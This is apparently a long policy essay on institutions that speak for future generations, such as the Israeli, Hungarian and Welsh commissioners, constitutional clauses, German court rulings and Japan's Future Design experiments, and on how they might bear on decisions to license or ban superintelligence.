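The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001, five months after Yosef Lapid, a member of a small liberal party, introduced the bill. The drafters complained in their notes, included in the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations*, that politicians solve their voters' present problems and leave the rest to "another government or another Knesset". They were concerned about technology as well as pollution. They mentioned genetic engineering and gave the Millennium Bug, a flaw in how older computers stored dates, as their example of poor foresight.

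The law covered twelve areas, including the environment, health, science and technology, but left out foreign and security policy. A committee of three Knesset members and three academics had to recommend at least two candidates who had not been active in party politics for the previous two years. The Speaker then appointed one of them for five years. The job went to Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had advised the Knesset's law committee. He had up to four staff and a yearly budget of two million shekels, about €400,000.

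Shoham received every bill that came before the Knesset. He could also demand information from ministries, local authorities and state companies, unless a minister thought that releasing it would endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety. In a decision about superintelligence, a government that saw AI as a race against a rival power could use this exception to withhold the technical evidence, and a commissioner with Shoham's powers would have no way to get it.

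Shoham's strongest power was his ability to delay bills. When he told the Speaker that a bill would particularly affect future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debates and give him "reasonable time" to collect data and write an opinion. This clause gave him no explicit veto, but he could decide how much time he needed, and a few months' delay can be enough to sink a bill with a deadline, such as one affecting the budget. A government with such a bill had a reason to negotiate with him before he asked for the time.

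He seldom used the power openly and preferred to raise the possibility of a delay in private. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes his explanation that a commissioner who delays bills "risks drawing antagonism from all sides".

Shoham used one of those private threats to push for a law that would bring disabled children into ordinary schools. He informally warned government representatives that he could use his power to delay, and the Knesset passed the law quickly. Delaying that bill would not have worried its opponents, so his leverage presumably came from other bills that the government needed soon. A power to delay normally favours caution, but Shoham used it here to get a law passed sooner. A proxy in the debate on superintelligence could try the same tactic, for example by holding up a budget until the government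 paid for safety research.

Rose and Hoffmann count 166 legislative initiatives during his term, including amendments to existing laws, and report that 93 of the 166 succeeded. That is a high rate for an office with four staff, although some of those measures might have passed without him.

Shoham's term ended in 2006, and although the law required a successor, the post stayed empty until the Knesset abolished it in 2010. Members complained about its cost and about how far it could interfere in their work. The cost was small even for a parliamentary budget, so the complaint about interference was probably the more important. One member objected that the Commission had gone beyond supplying facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad", which he considered the job of elected members. Any proxy for future generations is open to that objection, because supplying facts alone would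 do little to represent them.

### Hungary's ombudsman and the loss of his independence

Hungary's office began with a campaign by Védegylet, an environmental group whose name means "Protect the Future". Two bills failed before parliament passed a third almost unanimously at the end of 2007. To win the votes, the sponsors narrowed the mandate from justice between generations to the environment. Parliament elected the lawyer Sándor Fülöp as the first ombudsman in May 2008.

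Fülöp had strong formal protection. The president nominated him, and both his election and any removal during his six-year term required a two-thirds vote of parliament. He had 35 staff, most of them lawyers, and an annual budget of about 160 million forints, just under €1 million.

His powers went well beyond Shoham's. Anyone could send him a complaint about the environment. He could investigate it, demand confidential documents from companies, and enter a site where irreversible damage was imminent. Authorities had 30 days to answer his recommendations. He could ask the courts, including the Constitutional Court, to review a law or regulation, and could suspend environmentally harmful administrative measures during a legal review.

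In his first 18 months the office handled 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and took part in 81 consultations on draft laws. It stopped a change to the development plan for a district of Budapest that would have covered more land with buildings and paving, and it made a factory comply with noise rules. These were mostly local disputes in which the living complainants wanted much the same thing as their descendants would. The office wrote that protecting the present generation's environment "largely overlaps" with representing future generations.

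In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. In 2012 the ombudsman became a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the general ombudsman, and could use his powers only with the Commissioner's agreement. Fülöp, who had also come into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government, resigned that September. The two-thirds rule could protect him only from a hostile coalition with fewer than two thirds of the seats.

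The present deputy is Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer. Parliament first elected him in 2017, by 178 votes to 5 (Daily News Hungary, *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*), and later re-elected him with 163 votes (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, 2022). The general ombudsman nominated him both times, so he owes his job to the official whose consent he needs. His second term began in February 2023 and runs for six years.

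A dispute over forests shows the change's practical effect. In 2022 the Orbán government issued an emergency decree that allowed widespread clear-cutting, citing the need for firewood. Opposition politicians challenged it in the Constitutional Court, which did not rule on the substance for three years. Parliament wrote the rule into an ordinary statute in 2025. The president refused to sign it and warned that weakening nature protection could be unconstitutional, but parliament corrected only the formal errors. The Court then closed the case because the decree no longer existed.

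The ombudsman's office finally challenged the statute in November 2026, after Orbán's government had left office. Portfolio's *Két, még az Orbán-kormány ügyében hozott jogszabály miatt fordult Alkotmánybírósághoz az ombudsman* (2026) reports that Bándi had proposed the petition, and that the office filed it only after Imre Juhász, a former constitutional judge, took over as general ombudsman. A second petition challenges a decree that allows oil and gas extraction in protected natural areas. Both cases are pending, and the Court has no deadline for deciding them.

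Four years passed between the decree and the ombudsman's challenge to the rule it introduced. Trees that loggers felled in the meantime will take decades to replace. If a challenge to the launch of a superintelligence were similarly delayed, a court might be unable to undo anything by the time it ruled.

### The Welsh commissioner and the duty to reply

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the Welsh commissioner to "act as a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The First Minister, who heads the Welsh government, appoints the commissioner for seven years. Sophie Howe took up the post in 2016 and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. Walker has 27 staff and a budget of about £1.6 million a year, plus roughly £430,000 for particular projects. The government controls the budget, approves the number of staff posts, and can dismiss a commissioner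 who is unfit or unwilling to do the job.

The Act requires 56 public bodies, including government departments, to set objectives for seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. The commissioner advises these bodies, can ask them for internal information, and can review their work and make recommendations. A body need not follow a recommendation if it has a good reason or chooses another course, but it must publish its reply and explain any refusal. These powers do not allow the commissioner to stop or suspend a project.

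The office's best-known case concerned a planned motorway to carry M4 traffic around Newport. The route would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a low-lying landscape of drainage channels with protected wildlife sites. Howe opposed the road and argued for spending the money on public transport, walking and cycling. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the project in June 2019.

Howe's part in that decision is easy to exaggerate. The inspector who ran the public inquiry heard the objections and still recommended building the road. Drakeford gave its cost as his first reason for disagreeing, but said he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector to the environmental damage. Wildlife groups had made that environmental argument for years. Drakeford's predecessor, Carwyn Jones, had supported the road under the same Act and with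 the same commissioner, so the change of First Minister in December 2018 probably mattered more than anything Howe did. She may have helped by giving Drakeford a respectable official argument for a choice he was already inclined to make, but an adviser of this kind depends on having a leader who wants the advice.

Walker's record is mixed too. In the year to March 2025 his office gave advice or support 540 times and published a Future Generations Report with 50 recommendations, to which the Welsh government must respond. It also persuaded the government to strengthen planning rules so that health bodies do more to prevent illness. But Wales's Auditor General found that, while the Act had influenced planning and everyday decisions, it had not produced the intended system-wide change. Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration.

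### The United Nations and the European Union

According to the United Nations University, the Secretary-General announced a Special Envoy in October 2024 to help states carry out the Declaration on Future Generations, which UN members had adopted a month earlier. The university traces the idea as far back as a 1987 report. Nobody has taken up the post. Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that terms of reference and a budget proposal were ready by July 2025, but that the member states' budget committee had declined in June to fund the post. The 2026 draft budget also left it out.

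The UN's tracker of the Declaration, in *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms. The General Assembly has set up an informal working group, co-chaired by Jamaica and New Zealand, to consider the wider question. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will probably make any appointment. A less ambitious plan, for a network of officials across the UN to act as contact points for future generations, had a deadline of 30 June 2026. The UN's *Paragraph 31* lists it as in progress.

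Glenn Micallef of Malta became the first European commissioner for intergenerational fairness in December 2024, with youth, culture and sport in the same portfolio. As a member of the EU's executive, he can shape proposals before publication, but he also shares responsibility for his colleagues' decisions, so he is unlikely to campaign against an EU plan to build more powerful AI systems. Much of his portfolio concerns young people, who, unlike future generations, can speak for themselves.

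### Why the strongest offices did not last

Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compares eight independent offices that democracies set up to speak for future generations. He gives each office one point for every formal feature it has, such as a particular instrument, access to a stage of policymaking or a basis in primary law. The maximum is 21. Five of the results are:

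| Office | Years | Formal power (out of 21) | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | Downgraded to a deputy |
| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | Closed |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner | since 2012 | 13 | Active |
| Wales's commissioner | since 2016 | 12 | Active |
| France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations | 1993–1995 | 6 | Closed |

The philosopher Michael Kates argued that short-sighted democracies would never create a strong office of this kind, because the politicians who would have to approve it are the people it is meant to restrain. Rose finds that Israel and Hungary both did so, and during periods of weak growth and high unemployment, when one would expect politicians to care least about the distant future. Such an office seems harder to keep than to create. The two strongest lost their independence or disappeared, and all four offices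 that ended did so around a change of government. No surviving office can suspend decisions or bring legal action in its own right.

Weak offices did not always survive either. France's council had hardly any powers, and its president resigned in protest when the government resumed nuclear tests. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission closed in 2011, partly because of budget cuts. All the members of Malta's Guardian of Future Generations resigned in 2015 because they lacked the money to do the job. The Guardian has since resumed work with a budget of €70,000 a year, but Rose and Hoffmann still regard it as largely symbolic. Rose concludes that offices last longest when they have moderate power and when they and the politicians they advise depend on each other to some degree.

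Eight cases are little evidence that strong offices are more likely to end than weak ones. Rose classes three offices as strong and five as weak, and two of each group ended. If the Knesset had filled Shoham's post in 2006, the strong offices would have survived at a higher rate. The formal score also leaves out how an office used its powers, and Shoham used his carefully. The pattern is plausible mainly because the politicians involved in the Israeli case said openly that they resented the Commission's authority.

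Even the surviving offices have not been tested over the periods that matter for superintelligence. Rose's four closed offices lasted five and a half years on average, and the active ones had an average age of 15 years at the end of 2023. In the launch model described earlier, the best delay was 46 years when background risk was 0.1% a year. An office that persuaded one government to accept such a delay would have to survive perhaps ten more governments, and its opponents could try to close it after each election.

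### What they have said about advanced AI

Finland's parliament has come closest to the subject. Its Committee for the Future, set up temporarily in 1993 and made permanent in 2000, has 17 members of parliament. Its main task is to respond to a report on the future that each government must produce once per term. Since 1998 it has also assessed new technologies, and it has published reports on artificial intelligence, humanoid robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. It has four permanent staff and about €70,000 a year for research.

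The committee is a weak proxy for future generations. Its members answer to living voters, and their job is to think about the future rather than to represent future people. Rose and Hoffmann report that its studies are well regarded but have few readers, though ministries sometimes take them into account. Because members try to agree across party lines, they rarely pass resolutions that challenge the government. This would be a serious handicap in deliberation over superintelligence, where members who wanted a ban and members who wanted a national AI champion could probably agree only to call for further study.

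The committee may have more influence through its members than through its reports. Two long-serving members later became prime minister. A politician who has spent years discussing AI with researchers may handle a crisis better than one who has not, even if nobody read the reports. This effect is hard to measure, and a committee could produce it without representing future generations.

None of the work that Rose and Hoffmann list for the Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices concerns advanced AI. Israel's mandate would have allowed such work because the law named technology, but the office closed long before today's systems existed. Hungary's office would have to link AI to the environment, which it could probably do through data centres' use of electricity and water. Walker's five priorities are putting the Act into practice, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and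 the economy. He could fit AI under several of these, but the UK government makes most of the decisions that affect AI companies.

An office that came to superintelligence through data centres would also probably ask the wrong question. It might oppose a data centre for using too much water but have no view on the system engineers were training there. Moving the data centre to a rainier place would satisfy the objection without changing the risk of launching the system.

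### Whether they have pressed for building something new

All three offices have called for new policies, projects or institutions as well as objecting to others. Shoham supported a national council for civilian research and development, which would advise the government on science policy with future trends in mind. He also looked into replacing roads with tunnels to keep land open, and helped design a compulsory pension system. Fülöp promoted renewable energy and secured state money for gene banks that preserve agricultural varieties. Howe wanted better public transport instead of the motorway, and the Welsh office has helped set up a national centre for long-term thinking.

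The research council is the most interesting of these for the debate on superintelligence, because it shows a proxy for the unborn treating new knowledge as something they would want. Shoham thought he should leave later people the widest possible range of choices and oppose decisions that would severely narrow it, rather than try to work out exactly what they would need. This approach is close to the freedom brief, and it gave him reasons to support research as well as to protect the coastline.

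But the worst likely result of any of these projects was wasted money. None of these offices has had to decide whether to recommend something that might greatly benefit later people but might also kill everyone. Their support for tunnels and pensions is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept even a small risk from launching superintelligence.

### Why opposition to harmful projects is weak evidence

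The motorway, coastline and forest cases are weak evidence that proxies for the unborn are cautious by nature, because a proxy with no bias towards caution would have opposed most of the same projects. Suppose an office is equally likely to be biased against building things or to weigh costs and benefits fairly, and that a biased office would oppose a given harmful project 95% of the time and a fair one 90% of the time. One objection would then raise the probability of bias from 50% to about 51%, and five independent objections would raise it only to about 57%. These figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them.

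Relying on complaints adds to the problem, because an office then mostly hears about harm from action, even if harm from inaction is just as large. Citizens complained to Fülöp about factories and land-use plans that they could see or had read about. People are unlikely to complain about a medicine that was never developed, because those who would have benefited may not know that it was possible.

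The offices' powers push in the same direction. It is easier to give an official the right to object to a bill or suspend a permit than the right to make a government build something. Parliaments also chose which subjects the offices covered. Fülöp spent his time on the environment because the sponsors of the Hungarian law had narrowed his mandate to get the law passed, so his record reflects a parliamentary compromise at least as much as any view about what future generations want.

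Refusing a motorway also has different consequences from refusing superintelligence. If cancelling the M4 road had been a mistake, drivers would have sat in traffic and a later government could have built it. The harm from refusing superintelligence depends heavily on the background risk people would face without it, and a dispute over a road wouldn't show how large an office thinks that risk is.

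Offices for future generations that protected forests and coastlines often argued that damage would be irreversible, while restraint could be reconsidered later. The same reasoning supports delaying superintelligence, but not a ban that nobody could lift.

The offices have also avoided the hardest conflict, between the living and the unborn. Shoham at first defined future generations as people not yet born, but agreed to speak for living children too, which made his demands seem less like a threat to anyone alive. The Welsh Act's definition covers the unborn, yet the commissioner's reports often discuss today's young people and today's adults in old age. Combining the groups is sensible politics and does little harm on an issue like clean air, which everyone needs. With superintelligence, the earlier calculations suggest that a proxy might have to ask living people to give up more than half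 of their expected remaining years, which is far more than any commissioner has asked for.

Nuclear power would be a better test of how such offices weigh danger against benefit, because a new reactor can cut carbon emissions for decades but leaves waste for thousands of years, and refusing one also affects later people. An office that approved a reactor on strict conditions would at least show that it could accept some lasting risk for a lasting gain. The test would still be limited, because even the worst reactor accident would leave most of humanity alive to learn from it.

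## Constitutional clauses on future generations and the courts that apply them

Governments closed or weakened several offices for future generations within a few years of creating them. A constitutional clause is usually harder to remove, because changing it normally takes a large parliamentary majority or a referendum. If courts enforce such a clause, it could bind a government that licenses or bans superintelligence, even long after the clause's drafters have left politics.

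### How many constitutions mention future generations

Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, surveyed every national constitution, past and present, and found that 81 of the 196 then in force (41%) referred to future generations. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, cite the same survey for a share of "more than half", which does not match the survey's figure. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025) found that 15 of the 27 European Union member states had constitutional commitments to protect future generations.

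Older references to future generations mostly appear in preambles, next to words like "liberty" and "prosperity". In Verfassungsblog's *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2022), a summary of the survey, Araujo and Koessler report that drafters since 1990 have more often written about rights, needs and the environment, and that most references now take the form of state duties. They sort the subjects into the environment, natural resources, societal values and public finance. Averchenkova and colleagues, writing in June 2026, use a slightly different list that adds climate change and political representation, but neither list has a category for technology.

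Averchenkova and colleagues also separate the clauses by legal strength:

| Form | Example | What the text provides | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Kenya, 2010 | The people are "determined to sustain" the environment for future generations | Judges may use it to interpret other clauses |
| Guiding principle | Malawi, 1994 | State policy should "accord full recognition to the rights of future generations" | Guides policy, but may not compel a government to act |
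| State duty | Dominican Republic, 2015 | The state must protect the environment for present and future generations | Courts may make the state act or justify itself |
| Right | Bolivia, 2009 | Individuals and groups "of present and future generations" can exercise a right to a healthy environment | Someone may be able to sue |

A clause's wording can be a poor guide to its legal force. Malawi's constitution mentions the rights of future generations in a list of policy goals, so a Malawian court may be able to do less with that text than a Dominican court can do with a duty that doesn't mention rights. Even a legally binding right can be hard to enforce. Article 112 of Norway's constitution gives every person a right to a healthy environment and requires that the right be safeguarded for future generations. In 2020 the Norwegian Supreme Court held that the article had legal force but set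 a very high threshold for enforcing it, and let the government's Arctic oil licences stand.

### The German climate order of 2021

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) is the best-known attempt to turn such a clause into something a court can apply. Germany's 2019 climate act required emissions to be at least 55% below their 1990 level in 2030, and it set yearly emission amounts up to 2030 but none for later years. The complainants included German children, people living on the German coast and islands, and 15 people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

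Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility toward future generations. Because it sets an aim for the state and grants no individual rights, nobody can bring a constitutional complaint based on it alone. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless held that judges can enforce it, reasoning that if legislators alone decided what the article required, it could not correct their bias toward the short term. This reasoning is close to Thompson's worry about presentism.

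The judges held that unborn people do not yet carry fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect future generations' lives, but the duty is "objective", meaning that no individual can claim it as their own. So the complainants relied on their own rights, as people who expected to be living in Germany after 2030. The non-identity problem therefore did not arise, because the complainants already existed and parliament's decisions could not change who they were.

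The central argument then ran as follows.

1. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and warming rises roughly in line with the total ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed remaining budget.
2. The government's expert advisory council put Germany's budget from 2020 at 6.7 billion tonnes, for a 67% chance of holding warming to 1.75°C. The act allowed a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030.
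3. As the budget runs out, Article 20a requires ever stricter limits on anything that emits carbon dioxide, which at present means nearly everything people do.
4. So permission to emit now already restricts people's freedom after 2030, in law as well as in fact. The Court called this an "advance interference-like effect" and required the state to justify it, much as it would have to justify a direct restriction.
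5. The effect is irreversible. By the time the restrictions arrived, a complaint might be useless, so the complainants could sue at once.

The Court objected that parliament had used up most of the budget without planning for what came next, and might force later people into "radical abstinence". It did not find the 2030 amounts too high, because the estimates were too uncertain to support that finding. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set targets for the years after 2030. Parliament amended the act in the summer of 2021 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

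The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost on this argument because German restrictions would never apply to them. Two environmental associations presenting themselves as "advocates of nature" had no standing. The order benefits people who will be born in Germany in 2060 because their interests are much the same as those of children alive in 2021. Living and unborn people may have quite different interests in the timing of superintelligence.

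### Courts that went further, and courts that did not

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue on behalf of themselves, others of their generation and generations to come. The children, acting through their parents, had asked the courts to cancel every timber licence in the country. The Court based its ruling on each generation's responsibility to preserve nature for the next, and on the constitution's promise of "a balanced and healthful ecology". It sent the case back for trial and cancelled no licences itself. The children's own right would have been enough to get them into court, so the reference to later generations made less practical difference than its fame suggests.

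South Korea's Constitutional Court followed the German model more closely. In August 2024 it ruled on complaints from young people and small children, one of whom had not been born when the case was filed. The country's climate law set an emissions target for 2030 but none for 2031 to 2049. The judges found that, without later targets, the law failed to protect the complainants' environmental rights, and they gave the National Assembly until the end of February 2026 to fix it. They added that future generations will suffer more from climate change but have little part in present politics, so legislators have a heavier duty to plan ahead.

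*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues against the Philippine approach because lawyers have more coherent tools for the same purpose. The German order is some evidence for this, since it changed a major law without granting the unborn any rights.

Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in July 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held by a majority that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. The International Court of Justice treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing duties, not as a source of new ones. It also said that a state may break international law by granting licences for fossil fuel exploration. The existing duty concerns the climate and the environment, but if states adopted a treaty duty to prevent catastrophic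 harm from AI, the same reasoning could make a government answerable for a private company's AI launch that it had licensed.

### A ruling on the end of the world

A German case about a particle accelerator is a closer parallel to superintelligence than any of the climate rulings. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the new collider at the CERN laboratory would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. She asked the courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, push for a limit on the energy of the experiments.

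The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take up a complaint but said that the greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. When a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, that harm must be ruled out for practical purposes on current scientific knowledge. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way for it to happen, or experts cannot fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions and end any part it has in the project.

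She lost because she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...", according to the judges quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most of their colleagues disagreed. The Court held that everyone has to live with purely hypothetical dangers, since large experiments would otherwise be impossible. It also left the government to weigh scientific disputes, and limited the courts to checking that the government had done so responsibly.

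A claimant who feared superintelligence would have a much stronger case. Many others have given warnings like Hinton's, and researchers have published detailed accounts of how people could lose control of such a system. A risk of 10%, or even 1%, is not ruled out for practical purposes.

### A law that licenses superintelligence

Suppose the German parliament passed a law allowing a company to launch a superintelligence once a regulator estimated the launch risk at below 5%, and a twelve-year-old challenged it in the Constitutional Court.

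She could first argue that the state had failed to protect her life. This argument failed in the climate case because the Court steps in only when the state has done nothing or when its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. A law with mandatory tests and a regulator might well meet that standard. But the judges in that case relied partly on people's ability to adapt to a warmer country, for example with flood defences and cooler cities, and nobody can adapt to extinction. The collider standard therefore seems the better fit, and a 5% threshold would fail it.

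That would not rule out every licence. The collider standard goes back to a 1978 ruling on a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, in which the Court upheld Germany's nuclear licensing law. The law required the best available precautions, and the judges accepted the remote risk that remained. A law on superintelligence could be upheld on similar terms if it allowed a launch only when experts could exclude catastrophe about as confidently as they do for reactors. For now, such a law would delay any launch for an unknown length of time.

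Her second argument would concern freedom. If the launch created conditions that no later parliament could change, she would live under them for decades, and by then it would be too late to sue. This matches the climate case on irreversibility but not on the third step of the argument. In the climate case, the constitution itself was going to require the later restrictions. Nothing in it would require later parliaments to restrict anybody's freedom after a launch. The loss would come from the system or whoever controlled it, and Article 20a protects nature and animals, not self-government.

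The order points to a possible substitute. In discussing how to distribute freedom over time, the judges cited their rulings on the eurozone rescues, in which voters had complained that parliament was giving up control of the national budget. The Court held in those cases that the right to vote protects citizens against a parliament that signs away its successors' power to decide. A parliament that could not overrule the AI systems running the economy would have lost far more than control of a budget. No court has extended the right to such a case, but doing so would protect nearly the same thing as Thompson's trustee.

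### A law that bans superintelligence for good

If parliament banned superintelligence with no end date, researchers and companies could challenge the ban in court immediately, because it would restrict their freedom of research and their choice of occupation. They would probably lose for as long as experts could not rule out catastrophe. If safety research later succeeded, the ban would become harder to justify, and the German judges have said in the climate context that legislators must keep the law in line with new scientific findings.

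A patient might argue that the ban denied her a cure and so failed to protect her life. She would face the lenient standard that defeated the climate complainants, and would have to show that the banned system, if built, would have produced the cure. The collider judges would probably have called her claim hypothetical.

The argument from later freedom would be weak against a ban passed as an ordinary statute, because any later parliament could repeal it by a simple majority, even if its title said "permanent". In the climate case, the Court dismissed one complaint for a similar reason. The complainants had challenged a provision that let the government set emission amounts for the years after 2030, and the Court held that they could sue once the government used it.

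The argument would apply more strongly to a ban in the constitution, or in a treaty that allows no withdrawal, but such a ban would also be harder to challenge in court. German judges can strike down a constitutional amendment only if it violates one of a few unchangeable principles, such as democracy and human dignity. A ban on one technology probably would not violate them unless the agency enforcing it were outside parliament's control.

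German courts would be much more likely to block the launch of a superintelligence than to strike down a ban on one. This is because of their rules on irreversible harm and on what a claimant must show, not because of any finding about what unborn people would prefer. If the risk to humanity without superintelligence were high enough, these rules could lead judges to uphold a ban that lowered humanity's chance of survival, because nobody could prove the ban's harm in the required form.

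The remedy in the climate case would suit both laws, though. The Court told parliament to plan beyond 2030, but did not choose an emissions level or shut anything down. The same demand applied to a moratorium would require legislators to decide who judges whether superintelligence is safe, what research the state will fund in the meantime, and when parliament will vote again. A proxy told to protect future people's freedom to choose would ask for much the same.

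### What a court would still lack

The judges in the climate cases had an emissions budget in tonnes. Launch risk could in principle be budgeted in a similar way, because risks add up. A country that accepted a total risk of 2% could license two systems at about 1% each and then no more. But regulators cannot measure launch risk, and published estimates differ enormously. They could instead limit the computing power used to train a system, which they can measure, but better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computing can do, so a fixed limit would protect people less each year.

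The carbon budget was also very uncertain. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimated the world's remaining budget for 1.5°C at 420 billion tonnes from 2018, and said that uncertainty about the climate's response alone could shift the figure by 400 billion tonnes either way. The German judges used the estimates anyway, because the panel had reached them through a careful review process and was open about the uncertainty. They held that legislators must consider even mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, if these are reliable enough. A court could use a rough estimate of launch risk if it came from a body of similar standing. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 might become one.

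Causation would be harder to establish for superintelligence than for climate change. Germany produces about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide, and the Federal Constitutional Court held that it could not excuse inaction by pointing to other countries' emissions. By analogy, a government could not defend a licence by saying that China would build superintelligence anyway. But every tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany avoids reduces warming a little, whatever others do, whereas refusing to license a launch might prevent nothing if another country went ahead a month later. A court would have to decide whether a state is responsible for the catastrophe it permits or only for the difference its permission makes.

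Courts can apply these clauses only if someone brings a case. German rules let living people sue when their own rights are at stake, and on superintelligence such people could want opposite outcomes. A twelve-year-old might challenge a licence while a seventy-year-old with a failing heart challenged a delay, and neither would represent people born in 2150. Other countries allow a wider range of claimants. In Brazil, some of the largest political parties asked the Federal Supreme Court to protect future generations from the dismantling of environmental agencies. The judge in charge ordered a plan against deforestation within 60 days, before a colleague's request for more time halted the vote. Hungary's ombudsman can go to the Constitutional Court without having been harmed himself.

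None of these courts has authority over the companies most likely to build superintelligence, several of which are American. The US Constitution mentions "our Posterity" only in its preamble, and the Supreme Court held in 1905 that the preamble gives the government no power. A German child worried about an American launch could ask her own government to object, as the woman in Zurich did about the collider, but Germany had a vote at CERN and would have none on the launch.

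## Living people and AI systems asked to speak as future people

Offices and constitutional clauses take years to set up, and a court can act only after somebody sues. A simpler way to represent future people is to ask someone already taking part in a decision to speak as one of them. Researchers in Japan have developed this into a method called Future Design, building on an idea that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo published in 2015. Some participants join a discussion as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the others on behalf of people who will live later. Kobayashi's *Future Design Research* lists bringing people in this role into present-day political decisions as one of the method's goals.

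An assembly on superintelligence could adopt the method in an afternoon. Researchers have also tested it in controlled experiments, which nobody has done with commissioners or constitutional courts.

### The laboratory game

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2014 trial of the method with students at Kochi University of Technology. The analysis covered the choices of 180 students in 60 groups of three, with each group standing for one generation in a chain of five.

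A group had ten minutes to choose between two sums and agree how to split the one it chose. Option A paid the first group 3,600 yen but cut both options by 900 yen for every later group. Option B paid 2,700 yen and left later groups' options unchanged. Every group would get 2,700 yen if all chose B, but if all chose A, the payment would fall from 3,600 yen for the first group to nothing for the fifth. Choosing B cost each member about 300 yen, or $3, and later groups had no way to repay them.

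In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card with an extra task, which was to negotiate "not on behalf of him/herself" but for the groups that would follow. This person's pay still came out of the present group's money, so a successful proxy earned less.

Groups with a proxy chose B in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) for groups without one. The proxy also seems to have changed other people's minds. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the proxies' fellow members favoured B, compared with 28% of students in groups without a proxy. The difference in group choices was largest where at least one member had scored as ungenerous on a separate test of how people share money with a stranger. Those groups chose B in 13 of 21 cases with a proxy and in none of nine without one. When all three members were generous, the proxy made little difference.

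The evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups, because each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. If we compare the 12 chains, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Groups with a proxy also talked for nearly six minutes on average, compared with three and a half for the others, and the extra discussion may have had some effect by itself. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have wanted to please the professors running the session.

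Ten of the 33 proxies whose final opinion the researchers could identify supported option A, against the interests of the people they were supposed to speak for. They stood to gain about $3 each. A seventy-year-old speaking for the people of 2150 in a debate on superintelligence might have much more at stake, such as years of her own life.

### Replications, failures and a town's plan

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, repeated the game with 504 adults in Bangladesh. In Dhaka, the capital, only 25 of 84 groups chose the sustainable option, and adding a proxy made no difference. In farming villages, 67 of 84 groups chose it: 36 of 42 with a proxy and 31 of 42 without. The gap between the village groups with and without a proxy could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting a gap of this size would take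 about 175 groups in each condition.

The Dhaka result raises doubts about the method. In Kochi, proxies seemed to help most in groups with ungenerous members, but about 60% of the students there were generous on the sharing test. In Dhaka only about 20% were generous, and one person speaking for the future could not win over two others who were mainly interested in the money.

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential solution*, asked every participant in their Dhaka study to take the role of a future person. Each group first imagined being the next generation and said which option it wanted the previous generation to choose. The members then returned to their own position and made the real choice, with an anonymous vote if the two answers differed. More groups chose the sustainable option this way, and some self-interested people changed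 their minds. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, adapted the exercise for people deciding alone, and those who did it were 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably.

*The impact of imaginary future generations* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a real policy instead of a game. In an online survey in Taiwan in late 2021, half of the respondents were asked to imagine the lives of future people and answer as one. These respondents were 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax. Nobody had to pay the tax, so the survey measured opinions, not willingness to sacrifice. The paper also describes a study in which taking the role did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. In a large survey it describes, the role made people more willing to accept higher water charges,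 especially if they were already pessimistic about the future.

Future Design has also reached local government. Kobayashi reports that in 2015 researchers accepted a request for a long-term plan, running to 2060, for the town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture. In the exercises that Kamijo and colleagues describe in Japanese districts, some residents speak for the present generation and others for a later one, and the two sides negotiate a shared vision of the district's future. This is closer to real politics than a game about $3, but it is much harder to evaluate, because nobody will know until 2060 whether the residents who played Yahaba's future citizens asked for what those citizens want.

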